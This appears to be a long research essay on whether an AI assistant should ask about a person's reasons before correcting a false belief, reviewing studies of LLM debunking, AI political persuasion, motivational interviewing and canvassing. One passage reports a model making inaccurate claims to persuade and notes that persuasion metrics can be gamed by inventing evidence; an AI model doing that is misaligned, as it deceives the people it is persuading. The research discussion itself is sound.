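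Even so, the passage lowered belief by 26.8 points more than the unrelated chat, while the conversation lowered it by 36.6. The passage matched the myth but ignored the person's reasons, and it often avoided saying that the myth was false, yet it had nearly three quarters of the conversation's effect. An assistant can usually tell from the user's request which myth is involved, so in the teacher's case it could probably get most of the benefit without asking anything.

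Standard facts did much worse in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, August 2026), which reports experiments run within days of the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The participants, 472 in the first experiment and 1,042 in the second, all held a conspiracy theory about the shooting. They either discussed it with Google's Gemini, read a fact sheet or debated cats and dogs. The fact sheet had 15 points about the event, with citations to news organisations.

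Gemini lowered belief by 5.6 points more than the fact sheet in the Trump experiment (interval 1.5 to 9.7) and by 6.5 points more in the Kirk experiment (3.4 to 9.5). It lowered belief by 7.0 and 7.5 points more than the chat about pets, so the fact sheet lowered belief by only about one point more than that chat.

The Kirk result is firmer than the Trump result because it still holds under the most pessimistic assumptions about the people who dropped out. In the Trump experiment, 32 people dropped out of the conversation about the shooting, and nobody dropped out while reading the fact sheet. Under the same assumptions, the conversation's advantage over the fact sheet could be zero.

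The kind of belief may explain why a standard text produces most of the correction's effect for psychology myths and almost none for these theories. Nearly everyone who believes in learning styles believes roughly the same thing, so an assistant can answer it with one set of studies. After a shooting, one person may think that it was staged, another that a foreign government did it, and a third that the police are hiding something. A list of 15 facts won't address many of these theories. If this explanation is right, knowing the belief matters most when the assistant can't guess it from the topic.

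The format is another possible explanation. Gemini was instructed to persuade and had at least five rounds to do it, while a list leaves readers to work out what each fact implies for their theory. A fairer test would have given some people a single standard argument against the most common theories, much like a branching answer.

The cleanest comparison would keep the format the same and change only how well the text fits the reader. Corbett and Tangen describe a 2022 study by Dersch, Renkl and Eitel that did roughly this with teachers who had misconceptions about multimedia learning. Refutation texts that addressed each teacher's earlier answers changed their understanding more than standard refutation texts did. This is good evidence that the fit itself can help, and teachers are a relevant group to study. But it is one study on one subject, and the texts came from a set the researchers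 had written in advance, whereas an assistant would have to work out the right reply by itself.

### Tailoring to reasons and tailoring to people

If the assistant replies to the teacher's point about pupils who stop listening, it is tailoring the correction to the teacher's reason, and the reply bears on whether that reason is a good one. Opening with the cost to taxpayers because the teacher votes Conservative is tailoring to a party, and doesn't address the reason.

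The largest experiments on personalisation found little benefit. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults talked with AI models that tried to change their opinions on 707 political issues. The average conversation moved opinions by about 9 points out of 100. Personalising the conversation added 0.43 points (interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method of personalising added more than one point in any of the paper's three studies.

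Two of the methods combined people's opinions and explanations with nine details such as age, gender and party. The third gave the model only the person's starting opinion and their written explanation of it, which is much the same information that the models had in the conspiracy experiments. It didn't add more than a point either, so these results don't show that reasons help and demographics don't.

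One possible explanation for the small gain is that people could give their reasons during the conversation, which typically lasted seven turns. A model that started without those reasons could have learned them by the second or third message. The gain would then be the value of knowing the reasons in advance, which is what an assistant gets from asking first. If the assistant corrects the teacher straight away and the teacher replies, "But my visual learners stop listening when I talk", it has learned the reason without asking.

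The subject matter also differs. Opinions on tax or immigration depend partly on values, so there may be no single piece of evidence whose removal would change them. Belief in the moving flag is a factual mistake that the assistant can correct in a sentence. Knowing a person's reasons may help more with a mistake like this, although these experiments didn't test it.

Facts had a larger effect than personalisation. Models told to focus on information were 27% more persuasive than models simply told to be persuasive. Each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion, so personalisation had roughly the same effect as one or two more claims. This comparison is rough because the researchers didn't control the number of claims directly.

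Unfortunately, the claims didn't have to be true. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use information, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. This is a reason to be careful with all the results about changing minds, because an assistant can score well in experiments that measure how far people move by inventing evidence.

Hackenburg and colleagues also compared conversations with static messages of about 200 words. The conversations were 41% more persuasive with GPT-4o and 52% more with GPT-4.5, so the messages achieved 71% and 66% of the conversations' effect. Those figures are within the range that *Just the Facts* gave for its single message, so the two projects agree better than their headlines suggest. Back-and-forth conversation probably helps somewhat, but one message produces most of the effect.

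In *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025), people who received personalised replies from a bot moved 0.35 towards the truth on the study's scale, compared with 0.1 for a control group. The researchers attribute the difference to the presence of the bot, so it includes the effect of getting a reply at all and can't settle claims about personalisation.

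### How long the corrections last

In the original conspiracy experiments, Costello and colleagues contacted participants again after ten days and after two months, and found no significant change from their ratings straight after the conversation. About 14% didn't answer, but even if all of them had gone back to their original beliefs, the effect would still have been 12.7 points.

Other effects were less durable. In the political experiments, between 36% and 42% of the change remained after a month. In Corbett and Tangen's study, the conversation's lead over the unrelated chat shrank from 36.6 points to 20.0 in two months, partly because ratings in the unrelated chat group fell by 14 points, although nobody had corrected its members. The researchers had selected each person's highest rating, and an unusually high rating tends to be lower the next time.

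It isn't clear that tailoring makes a correction last longer. Only the textbook experiment followed both a tailored and a standard correction over time, and the gap between them stayed about the same. At two months, the standard passage was still 11.9 points ahead of the unrelated chat, a better result than Ferrero and colleagues got with their refutation texts.

Costello, Rabb and colleagues tested whether people who had discussed one shooting would be slower to believe conspiracy theories about the next event. Two months after the Trump conversations, participants were less likely to think that the truth about a second attempt on his life would stay hidden. The Kirk conversations had no such effect on beliefs about a shooting at a church in Michigan. A small drop in other conspiracy beliefs was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for who had returned to the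 survey. The follow-up surveys asked about different beliefs, so they do not show how long the original corrections lasted.

### Every group answered the questions

In all of the conspiracy experiments and in the textbook experiment, participants in every group explained their beliefs *before* the conversation or reading began. The people who read the fact sheet had already described what they thought had happened, listed their evidence and rated a summary of their view. The people who read the textbook passage had already explained why they believed the myth, and the people who talked about cats and dogs had explained their beliefs too.

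These experiments therefore test how an assistant uses the answer. They can't show whether asking helped, because every group was asked.

Answering the questions can't have caused the large falls in belief by itself, because the groups with unrelated chats answered the same questions and their beliefs barely moved during the experiment. But answering could have made people more willing to listen to the correction that followed, or more determined to resist it. Comparing the conversations with the fact sheet and the textbook passage wouldn't show this, because the effect would have been the same for all three.

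A question could also change a belief before anyone measures it. In the standard procedure, people first rate their belief after answering both questions about their reasons. If writing down the evidence for a theory makes a person doubt it, the first rating already reflects that doubt.

*Just the Facts* checked part of this with the group that gave its rating earlier. That group's average starting belief was 82.5, compared with 80.5 in the standard group, which had answered one more question by then. The two-point difference could easily be chance (interval −1.0 to 5.0), so the second question seems to have had little effect on belief. The earlier group's condition is called "Belief-First", which is a bit misleading because everyone in the experiment had already explained their reasons, in answer to the first question, before rating anything.

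The models also asked questions during the conversations. In the Trump experiment, where few facts were available, Gemini devoted about five percentage points more of its sentences to questions that prompt reflection than GPT-4 had in earlier conversations about well-known theories. The Trump conversations still worked, so perhaps the questions made up for some of the missing facts. But Gemini also urged caution and recommended reliable sources more often, and the researchers didn't vary any of these behaviors separately.

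### An experiment that would isolate asking

To find out what asking does, researchers would have to vary whether the assistant asks separately from whether it tailors the correction. An assistant normally can't tailor a correction to reasons it hasn't asked for, but researchers could collect those reasons well in advance.

Suppose researchers recruit many teachers who believe in learning styles. The teachers fill out a long questionnaire about education, explaining their views on twenty subjects, including learning styles. A month later, each teacher asks an assistant for help with a seating plan. Half must answer "What makes you think this will help?" before they are corrected, and the other half get the correction immediately. Within each half, some teachers get a standard correction and others get one that responds to the reasons they gave in the questionnaire.

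| | Standard correction | Correction that responds to last month's reasons |
|---|---|---|
| **No question today** | Ordinary direct correction | The assistant knows the reasons without asking |
| **Question today** | The teacher answers, but the assistant ignores it | The teacher answers, and the correction fits their reasons |

The model would receive only last month's answers, even for teachers who have just written new ones. Otherwise asking would also give the model newer information, which would mix the two effects again. Comparing the rows would then show how answering the question affects the teacher, and comparing the columns would show how knowing the reasons affects the correction.

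A fifth group could receive a correction that the model had written for a different believer. It would be as detailed and confident as a tailored one but would address that other person's reasons. If it worked nearly as well, the assistant could write one good answer to the most common reasons without first asking users what they believe. A much weaker effect would support asking.

All the teachers would already have explained their views once, and some of the effect might last a month. Adding a group that had never explained its views would help check this. Because the myth is so popular, the researchers could find such people by recruiting teachers at random. They would also have to leave out the usual rating just before the correction, because that is also a form of elicitation. With random assignment, a rating afterwards is enough.

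The experiment would need to be large. After the standard conversation in *Just the Facts*, ratings had a standard deviation of 24.6 points. Given that variation, the experiment would need about 1,050 people who answer the question and as many who don't to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point effect of asking. Testing whether tailoring helps three points more after a question would take about four times as many people in total.

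The researchers should also count the teachers who leave when the question appears. Paid participants will usually answer one more question, but a teacher with a class arriving in ten minutes may not.

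## Does being asked and heard make people less resistant?

A correction can annoy someone even when it is true and addresses what they actually believe. Many counsellors think this annoyance is the main obstacle to changing someone's mind, and that a good question avoids it. Their best-known method is motivational interviewing, which the psychologists William Miller and Stephen Rollnick developed while working with problem drinkers. Some political campaigners use a similar approach on voters' doorsteps. Both methods can work, but both combine listening with information or persuasion. The one large experiment that separated listening from persuasion found that listening didn't help to change minds.

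### The urge to correct

When someone describes a bad habit or a false belief, most helpers want to put it right at once. Counsellors call this the righting reflex. It causes trouble when the other person has mixed feelings about changing. A man who drinks heavily may know that drinking is hurting his marriage but dread giving it up. If the counsellor argues for stopping, the man tends to hear himself argue for drinking.

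Motivational interviewing tries to reverse those roles. It relies on the hypothesis, described in *Mechanisms of Action of Brief Alcohol Interventions Remain Largely Unknown*, that people are more likely to be persuaded by what they hear themselves say. Counsellors call statements in favour of changing "change talk" ("I'd like to remember my weekends") and statements in favour of staying the same "sustain talk" ("It's the only way I can relax"). They try to draw out more change talk and less sustain talk.

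The theory also depends on reactance, people's resistance when they feel their freedom to decide is under pressure. Kalla and Broockman (2019), in *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation*, add that people protect their self-image. Changing your mind may mean admitting you were wrong, and giving in to an argument can make you feel easy to manipulate.

It's unclear how much of this applies to a plain statement of fact. "Matching lessons to learning styles doesn't do much for results" leaves the teacher free to seat the class however they like, while "You should stop using learning styles" puts pressure on that choice. An assistant can probably avoid some reactance by writing the first sentence instead of the second, without asking anything.

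### Elicit, provide, elicit

Motivational interviewing allows the counsellor to give information. *A postpartum vaccination promotion intervention using motivational interviewing techniques* (Gagneur, Lemaître and colleagues, 2018) lists its core skills as asking open questions, affirming, listening reflectively, summarising, and informing or advising only with permission. Counsellors often give information in a sequence called elicit-provide-elicit. They ask what the person knows, ask permission and inform, then ask what the person makes of it.

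Suppose a mother tells a nurse that she is putting off her son's measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine. The nurse asks, "What have you heard about it?" The mother says that a friend's boy showed signs of autism soon after getting the vaccine, but that she is afraid of measles too. The nurse repeats both worries back to her and asks, "Would it be all right if I told you what researchers have found about autism?"

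The mother nods. The nurse explains that studies of hundreds of thousands of children have found no more autism among vaccinated children, and that the signs often appear at about the age when children get the vaccine, so some parents will see them soon after the shot by coincidence. Then the nurse asks, "What do you make of that?" The mother says it makes sense, but she'd still like to know what to do if he gets a fever.

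The opening question let the nurse find out which fear to address. The closing question showed that the mother had followed the explanation. It also brought out a practical worry the nurse might never have guessed. Asking permission leaves the mother in charge of the conversation, but only if she can really say no.

That condition makes permission a poor fit for some facts. If a user is about to mix bleach with ammonia, the assistant should tell them not to, whether or not they would like a summary of the chemistry. And a user who asks whether something is true has already given permission. The teacher is a better case for it, because they asked for a seating plan and not for a review of the research. Even there, the assistant can offer a choice without stopping to wait for an answer:

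> "I've put the children who work well together at the same tables, because the research on seating by learning style is pretty discouraging. I can go through the studies or redo the plan by style if you'd like."

### What the whole method achieves

Trials of motivational interviewing mostly find small benefits. *Impact of Computer-Mediated Versus Face-to-Face Motivational-Type Interviews on Participants' Language* cites a meta-analysis of 119 studies that found an average effect of d = 0.22. If the outcomes follow a bell curve, about 59% of the people who had the interviews did better than the average person in the comparison groups, compared with 50% if the interviews had no effect. The method mainly targets behaviours such as drinking, drug use and diet, so this average is weak evidence about correcting factual mistakes.

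Vaccination is closer to the problem an assistant faces, because a parent's decision often rests partly on a false belief. In their first study in Quebec, Gagneur and colleagues offered mothers a 20-minute session in the maternity ward a day or two after the birth. At seven months, 75.9% of the babies whose mothers had the session were up to date with their vaccines, compared with 68.6% of babies whose mothers had not been approached. The gap was 3.2 percentage points at three months and 4.9 at five.

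The researchers didn't assign mothers at random. When they also counted the mothers who had agreed to a session but never had one, the gap at seven months fell from 7.3 points to 5.7. The session also covered the diseases, how well the vaccines work, the timetable and the side effects, and the comparison group got no session at all, so the extra vaccinations could have come from the listening, the facts or the reminder to vaccinate.

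A later, larger study in four Quebec hospitals, *Promoting vaccination in maternity wards* (Gagneur, Battista and colleagues, 2019), found that the share of parents who "certainly" intended to vaccinate at two months rose from 78% before the session to 90% after it, while vaccine hesitancy fell from 27% to 16%. These 1,223 parents came from one arm of a randomised trial, but the researchers didn't give the other arm the second questionnaire, so the changes can't be compared between the two arms. Some parents may also have given the answer they thought the friendly research assistant wanted.

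*A postpartum intervention for vaccination promotion by midwives using motivational interviews* reports a French trial that did have a comparison group. It randomly assigned 733 mothers to either an interview with a trained midwife or a leaflet. The interview lowered hesitancy by 5.8 points more than the leaflet on a 100-point scale, and raised the intention to vaccinate by 0.6 points more on a ten-point scale. This is better evidence for the method, but a leaflet is a weak comparison, and the trial had no group in which a midwife simply explained the same facts.

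The least encouraging result comes from a trial in which clinicians made the direct statement first. In *Tiered Clinician Vaccine Communication Strategy to Improve Childhood Vaccine Uptake*, Opel, Robinson and colleagues (2025) randomised 24 American clinics and followed 937 children whose parents had negative attitudes to vaccines. Clinicians in half the clinics learned to open with an assumption, such as "Sara is due for 2 shots today", and to switch to motivational interviewing if the parent resisted. By 19 months, 22.2% of the children in those clinics had received every vaccine on time, compared with 18.2% in the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Children in Washington State benefited somewhat and those in Colorado did not, but the researchers chose to split the results by state only afterwards.

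Opel and colleagues chose the blunt opening because, in earlier observational studies, parents voiced less resistance when the doctor began that way than when the doctor asked something like "How do you feel about vaccines today?" The question may make refusing seem like a normal option, or doctors may ask it mainly when they already expect an argument. Either way, these studies are a reason not to assume that an open question always lowers resistance.

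None of these trials removed only the opening question or only the request for permission. Opel and colleagues write that they know of no experiment on childhood vaccines that has tested even the full method of motivational interviewing by itself. They seem to overlook the French trial, although the French researchers measured attitudes, not vaccinations.

### Confrontation and resistance

Part of the case for motivational interviewing is that the alternative does harm. In *Toward a Theory of Motivational Interviewing*, Miller and Rose trace the idea to a study in which Miller trained nine counsellors to deliver the same behaviour therapy to problem drinkers, and three supervisors ranked the counsellors by how much empathy they showed. The rankings predicted about two thirds of the variation in how much clients were drinking six months later. With only nine counsellors, that figure is very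 uncertain, but it suggested that the counsellor's manner might matter a lot.

In *Enhancing motivation for change in problem drinking* (1993), Miller, Benefield and Tonigan randomly assigned 42 problem drinkers to a two-session check-up with a confrontational counsellor, the same check-up with a counsellor who focused on the client's own point of view, or a waiting list. Clients resisted more when the counsellor was confrontational, and those who resisted more had worse outcomes a year later. The more a counsellor confronted a client, the more that client was drinking at one year (r = 0.65).

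The researchers randomised the two styles, which didn't differ in their overall effect on drinking, though the trial was too small to rule out a real difference. They didn't randomise the amount of confrontation within each session, so that correlation doesn't show that confrontation makes drinkers worse, although people often cite it as evidence. A counsellor may confront the clients who deny that they have a problem, and those clients might have gone on drinking whatever anybody said. The trial's firmest result is that confrontation provokes resistance during the session.

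An assistant that writes "the research gives little support for that" isn't confronting anyone in this sense, so even clear evidence against confrontation would be only weak evidence against polite, direct correction.

Magill and colleagues tested the theory more broadly in a meta-analysis of 36 studies with 3,025 participants, outlined in the *Proceedings of the 14th annual conference of INEBRIA* (2017). *Mechanisms of Motivational Interviewing for Antiretroviral Medication Adherence in People with HIV* summarises the results. When counsellors advised, confronted or directed, clients produced more sustain talk, as the theory predicts. But when counsellors used the recommended techniques, clients produced more of both change talk and sustain talk. The total amount of change talk didn't predict whether people changed, although its share of the conversation did. The analysis didn't support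 the part of the theory that credits the relationship between counsellor and client.

So drawing people out gets them to say more on both sides, and what they say depends partly on what the counsellor asks about. *Active Ingredients and Mechanisms of Change in Motivational Interviewing for Medication Adherence* covers 66 sessions with patients who had schizophrenia. When therapists asked about *not* taking medication, patients replied with sustain talk 58% of the time and change talk 8% of the time. When therapists asked about both sides, patients replied with sustain talk 19% of the time and change talk 36% of the time.

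If the same holds for beliefs, asking a teacher "What makes you think that matching works?" will mostly bring out arguments for matching. Asking "What do you like about seating by learning style, and what bothers you about it?" should also bring out some doubts, if the teacher has any.

### Chatbots that use the method

Language models can imitate a motivational interviewer quite well. In an automated assessment, the chatbot in *A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Counsellor Chatbot* (2025) kept to the method's standards in 98% of its utterances, a higher rate than human counsellors achieved. The 106 smokers who used it rated its empathy below that of a typical human counsellor. A week later, their confidence that they could quit had risen by 1.7 points on a scale from 0 to 10. However, the study had no comparison group, and smokers who feel more able to quit may still not do so.

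*Informational briefing followed by LLM-guided motivational interview increases MMR vaccination intent* reports a randomised trial from August and September 2025 with 180 American parents who had doubts about the MMR vaccine. Half read four panels of information about the vaccine and then had a motivational interview with a language model. The other half read and chatted about car seats. The interview group ended about one point higher on a seven-point scale of intention to vaccinate (95% confidence interval 0.72 to 1.34).

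That is a fairly large effect, but either the facts or the interview could have caused it, because both were about vaccines in one group and car seats in the other. These parents also got the information before the questions, so the trial supports correcting first and then asking at least as much as it supports asking first.

An older style of chatbot did less well when the comparison group also received information about vaccines. In *Effects of a Theory- and Evidence-Based, Motivational Interviewing–Oriented Artificial Intelligence Digital Assistant*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) randomised 177 vaccine-hesitant adults in Hong Kong. One group had five weeks of lessons about COVID-19 vaccines with a chatbot that used motivational interviewing, and the other received weekly links to government websites. The chatbot had no statistically significant effect on hesitancy, the main outcome, but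 it increased people's readiness to get vaccinated and their trust in the government's information, each by about half a standard deviation straight after the programme.

There is little other evidence. *New Doc on the Block* (Karve, Calpey and colleagues, 2025) found 15 studies of AI systems that used motivational interviewing, and only three were randomised trials. Two of those compared the method with a chatbot designed to be confrontational. Designers already know not to build a confrontational assistant, so they need a comparison with a chatbot that answers politely and directly. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Motivational Interviewing in Health Behavior Change* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, June 2026) still described the evidence on language models as limited.

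### Conversations on the doorstep

Deep canvassing applies some of the same ideas to politics. A canvasser knocks on a door, asks what the voter thinks about an issue, and listens without judging. The two also swap stories from their own lives. The Monkey Cage, a political science blog, describes the first well-known test, published by David Broockman and Joshua Kalla in 2016. Canvassers in South Florida talked with voters about transgender people for around ten minutes each. In a randomised trial with 501 voters, these conversations reduced prejudice for at least three months.

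Kalla and Broockman then ran three larger experiments, with 230 canvassers and 6,869 voters, to find out which parts were necessary. In the first, about unauthorised immigrants, some voters had the full conversation. Canvassers asked for their views, exchanged stories with them (often about a time when somebody had shown them compassion), corrected common misconceptions and made arguments. Other voters had the same conversation without the stories. A third group talked briefly about something unrelated.

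The table gives the effects in standard deviations, averaged over everyone who came to the door, including those who soon ended the conversation.

| Topic and format | Stories in the conversation | Effect (d) |
|---|---|---:|
| Transgender people, 2016 study | The canvasser's, the voter's and a video | 0.16 |
| Immigrants, full version | The canvasser's and the voter's | 0.08 |
| Immigrants, short version | None | 0.02 |
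| Transgender people, full version | The canvasser's, the voter's and a video | 0.08 |
| Transgender people, video version | A video only | 0.08 |
| Transgender people, by phone | The canvasser's and the voter's | 0.04 |

An effect of 0.08 is small. In the immigration experiment, voters strongly supported 33% of the inclusive policies after the full conversation, compared with 29% after the unrelated one. But the effect lasted at least four months, during an election campaign in which President Trump was attacking immigrants.

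The short version is the most relevant to an assistant, because it amounts to asking people what they think and then correcting them. It had no detectable effect, which shows that asking for someone's view isn't enough to make ordinary arguments work on a subject like this. But no group heard the corrections without the question, so the result doesn't show that asking is useless.

The video version raises further doubt about the value of being heard, because voters apparently didn't need to tell a story of their own. Canvassers showed them a film of a transgender woman describing how a restaurant manager tried to make her use the men's toilets. The canvassers didn't tell their own stories or ask for the voter's, yet the average effect was the same. However, the comparison was too imprecise to rule out a meaningful difference, and canvassers still listened without judging while they discussed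 the film.

### Separating the listening from the story

Santoro, Broockman and colleagues (2025), in *Listen for a change?*, finally varied the listening by itself. Trained canvassers spoke by video with 1,485 Americans about unauthorised immigration for about ten minutes each. The researchers randomly assigned whether the canvasser would tell a persuasive story about an undocumented immigrant and, separately, whether the canvasser would practise high-quality, non-judgemental listening.

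The story reduced prejudice and changed views on policy, and the effect was still there five weeks later. Listening improved people's opinion of the canvasser and made them think more about what they heard, but it didn't make the story more persuasive.

This is a problem for the theory that good listening persuades partly by making people think harder and like the speaker more. Here it did both, but it didn't change people's views on immigration any further. Kalla and Broockman's earlier experiments had removed the listening and the stories together, so the stories may have produced most of the effect. In *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?* (2023), Kalla and Broockman also found support for "perspective-getting", in which people hear about the experiences of someone in the other group.

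This result is consistent with *Just the Facts*, in which a model that knew people's reasons for their conspiracy beliefs lost most of its effect when it could not use facts and arguments. The useful content was a story for immigration and evidence for conspiracy theories, but in both cases what the persuader said seems to have mattered more than how much attention the other person got.

Still, the experiment didn't directly test questions from an AI assistant. The canvassers were people, and participants could see them paying attention, which may have had more effect than the same words from a chatbot would. Attitudes to immigrants also involve sympathy and values, so a story can change how somebody feels about the group without correcting a belief. Listening might work differently when the disagreement is over a fact.

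### Mistakes and mixed feelings

Motivational interviewing would probably do less for factual mistakes than for drinking, because it was designed for people who are ambivalent. The drinker already has reasons to stop, such as the headaches and the arguments at home, and the counsellor's job is to get him to say them. A teacher who believes in learning styles may have no doubts to draw out, and questioning can't elicit evidence from a meta-analysis the teacher has never seen.

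If the drinker says he wants to be a better father, the counsellor also has nothing to correct. But an assistant that only reflected back the teacher's claim about test scores and asked how the teacher felt about it would leave out the correction, which is the one useful thing it could add.

It is also unclear whether people resist factual corrections in the way the theory predicts. Conspiracy believers in *Just the Facts* changed their minds about as much when they heard in advance that the conversation would be a debate. But they had volunteered for a study, so they may have been unusually willing to argue.

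Many real cases involve both a mistake and mixed feelings. The mother in the clinic was wrong about autism and also torn between two fears. The nurse could correct the mistake with evidence, but the decision about the vaccine was still the mother's, so it made sense to ask her questions about it. Similarly, once the teacher accepts that matching doesn't help, they may still be unsure whether to give up a routine the class enjoys. Asking what the teacher wants from the routine would make more sense then than before the correction.

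### Goodwill

Listening may keep the conversation going even if it doesn't change anyone's mind right away. People in Santoro's experiment thought better of a canvasser who had listened. Someone who likes the person correcting them may stay for the rest of the explanation or come back with another question. Clinicians often take this view of conversations about vaccines. *Confidence Starts with Trust*, from the American children's hospital Children's Mercy, argues that parents rarely gain confidence from a single conversation and that it grows through trust and continued contact.

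It is plausible that being heard makes people come back, but the support for this is mostly clinical experience, and none of these trials tested it. The little evidence on whether people stay doesn't favour longer conversations. About 70% of the voters whom canvassers reached for the full immigration conversation completed it. In Hong Kong, people completed 76% of the required sessions with the chatbot, compared with 89% in the group that only received links. The chatbot programme took an hour a week, so its lower completion rate may have nothing to do with the interviewing style.

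Goodwill also matters more to a family doctor, who will see the same parent at every check-up, than to an assistant that may never discuss learning styles with this teacher again. A teacher who came for a seating plan would probably feel more goodwill after getting a good one than after being asked about their beliefs.

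## Can the question itself weaken or harden a belief?

People who try to explain a belief sometimes find they have less support for it than they thought, while others become more convinced. Either can happen before the assistant corrects anything, so asking may make the correction easier or harder to accept. Most of the measured effects are small, and one of the more encouraging ones may have little to do with asking.

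### A chatbot that only asks questions

Street epistemology is a way of talking with people about how they came to believe something and how much they should trust that process, without arguing against the belief. Meyer, Enders and colleagues (2024) tried it in *Using an AI-powered "street epistemologist" chatbot and reflection tasks* with a GPT-4 chatbot named Chip. Chip was instructed to ask one question at a time, and participants knew in advance that it would not state facts or opinions of its own.

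Participants first rated seven conspiracy theories from 0 to 10. The researchers wanted believers who still had some doubts, so they kept those who rated at least one theory 6 or higher and picked the theory each person had rated closest to 8. (The paper gives the upper limit as 9 in one passage and 10 in another.) The researchers then randomly assigned these people to one of three tasks. Some talked with Chip for about five minutes, first about their reasons and then about their doubts. Others wrote down their reservations about the theory, and the rest wrote down their reasons for believing it. A separate group wrote down reservations about an ordinary claim, such as that spicy food is good for the metabolism. Everyone rated their claim again immediately afterwards.

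One participant thought the financier Jeffrey Epstein had been murdered to protect his associates. Chip asked where the idea came from, whether the participant had any doubts, and how they would respond to evidence for the official account. The participant replied that they would have to accept undeniable proof. Chip offered none and ended by summarizing what the participant had said.

Belief fell slightly in all four groups. Applying the researchers' regression to the average age, education, sex and race of their sample gives falls of roughly 0.4 points out of 10 after talking with Chip or listing reasons, and 0.65 after listing reservations. The differences between groups could all be due to chance, so there is no sign that five minutes with the chatbot lowered belief more than an empty text box did.

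Ratings of the food claims fell by roughly 0.35 points, nearly as much as ratings of the conspiracy theories did after a talk with Chip. If reflection caused that drop, it can weaken a belief whether or not the belief is true. Asking people for doubts will tend to produce them, whatever the belief. A teacher who rightly thinks that learning styles are a myth could probably come up with reservations about that view if an assistant asked for them. Meyer and colleagues warn that chatbots could use the method to weaken belief in true claims.

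### What might have happened anyway

Costello and colleagues gave their comparison group an unrelated chat between the two ratings, but Meyer and colleagues had every participant reflect on the belief before rating it again. The Meyer study therefore can't show what the second ratings would have been without reflection.

They might well have been lower. Suppose a woman half-believes two of the theories. Her usual rating for each is 7, but she answers a bit higher or lower depending on her mood. Today she gives one an 8 and the other a 6, and the researchers pick the one with the 8. If they ask her about it again, her answer will on average be closer to 7, even though she hasn't changed her mind. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and it occurs whenever researchers select people or answers for being unusually high and then measure them again.

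Other experiments suggest how large this fall could be. On a 100-point scale, Chip's effect was about 4 points. After an unrelated chat, belief fell by 4 points in Corbett and Tangen's study and by 1.4 in *Just the Facts*. These studies chose beliefs in different ways, so the comparison is loose, but ordinary fluctuation could explain between a third and all of Chip's effect.

It is also a bit suspicious that listing reasons *for* a theory lowered belief about as much as talking with Chip did. Perhaps any kind of thinking exposes a shaky belief. But regression to the mean would affect both results, so it may explain why opposite tasks had similar effects.

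Ratings didn't reliably fall among people who said it was extremely important that their view was accurate, or among those most inclined to see conspiracies. Meyer and colleagues suspect the first group were really expressing confidence in their belief. Reflection may be less likely to change confident people's minds. Their ratings may also be steadier, which would leave less room for regression to the mean.

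### Finding out how little you know

The illusion of explanatory depth is a better-known reason to expect questions to weaken beliefs. People mistake their familiarity with a thing for an understanding of how it works, and discover the gap when they try to explain it. In an example from a Brown University article (2012), most people feel they understand how a toilet works until someone asks them to explain it.

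*Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding* (Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues, 2013) tested whether the same thing happens with politics. In the first experiment, 198 Americans rated how well they understood six policies, including a flat tax and merit pay for teachers. They then explained, step by step, how two of the policies work. Their average rating of their understanding fell from 3.82 to 3.45 on a seven-point scale.

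Their opinions also became slightly more moderate. Fernbach and colleagues measured extremity as distance from the middle of the scale, so it ran from 0 to 3. Among people who gave their position both before and after explaining, average extremity fell from 1.41 to 1.28. The researchers worried that people who had just given a poor explanation might feel obliged to tone down their earlier answer, so they had a second group state a position only after explaining. That group's average was 1.19, lower than the first group's starting point.

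In the second experiment, 112 people either explained how a policy works or listed reasons for supporting or opposing it. Only explaining made positions more moderate. In the third, 92 people could donate a 20-cent bonus to a campaign group. Those with strong views were less likely to donate if they had explained the policy than if they had listed reasons.

This result hasn't held up well, though it would be useful for an assistant. Crawford and Ruscio (2021), in *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*, repeated the second experiment twice, with 306 and 405 people, and the third once, with 343. Participants again felt they understood the policies less well after explaining them, but their positions didn't become more moderate. In FORRT's online record of replications, the entry on *Political Extremism is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*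 lists one other attempt, by Walker and others in 2023, which also failed.

So an assistant could ask the teacher, "How would sitting at the visual table help a child learn fractions?" The teacher might struggle to answer and feel less sure that they understand learning styles, but remain just as keen on the seating plan. Asking could still help, because people who have just noticed a gap in their understanding may listen more closely to an explanation. These experiments didn't test that, because participants didn't get an explanation afterwards.

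Even if the original result had held up, making beliefs more moderate doesn't necessarily make them more accurate. Someone who is strongly and correctly convinced that vaccines don't cause autism would end up with a less accurate view if they moderated it.

### Defending what you have just said

Crawford and Ruscio did replicate an older finding that people who justify a belief tend to hold it more strongly afterwards. Fernbach and colleagues suggest that this happens because people can easily find reasons by appealing to values, hearsay or a general principle, without knowing how anything works, and mostly remember the points in favour. In Fernbach and colleagues' own second experiment, listing reasons didn't make people's views more extreme overall, but it seemed to do so for people who simply said that the policy was good or bad.

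Meyer's participants became *less* sure after listing reasons. Regression to the mean would have lowered their ratings anyway, so it could have hidden a small increase in conviction. Together, the studies give some support to the worry that asking "Why do you believe that?" will harden a belief. They also give a mild reason to ask the teacher how the plan would work or what result to expect.

A stated view can also get in the way of the correction itself. Researchers who study advice measure this by asking for an estimate, giving some advice and asking for a final estimate. Then they calculate:

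weight on advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

If the teacher predicts that matching lessons to learning styles will add 15 marks, the assistant says 1, and the teacher settles on 11, the weight given to the advice is (11 − 15) / (1 − 15), or about 0.29. The weight is 0 if the teacher ignores the advice and 1 if the teacher adopts it completely. When the estimate and the advice are equally likely to be right, a sensible weight is about 0.5. People typically give advice less weight than they should, partly because they know the reasons for their own estimate but can't see the adviser's.

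The measure requires an initial estimate, so it can't show how much weight the teacher would have given the same advice without being asked for one. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) describes a way to avoid this problem for yes-or-no decisions, using a separate group that never sees the AI's answer. Suppose 40% of that group disagree with the AI about a case, but only 10% of the people who see its answer do. The advice has removed 30 of a possible 40 percentage points of disagreement, so the acceptance rate is 75%. An experimenter could compare that figure with the rate among people who had to answer before seeing the advice.

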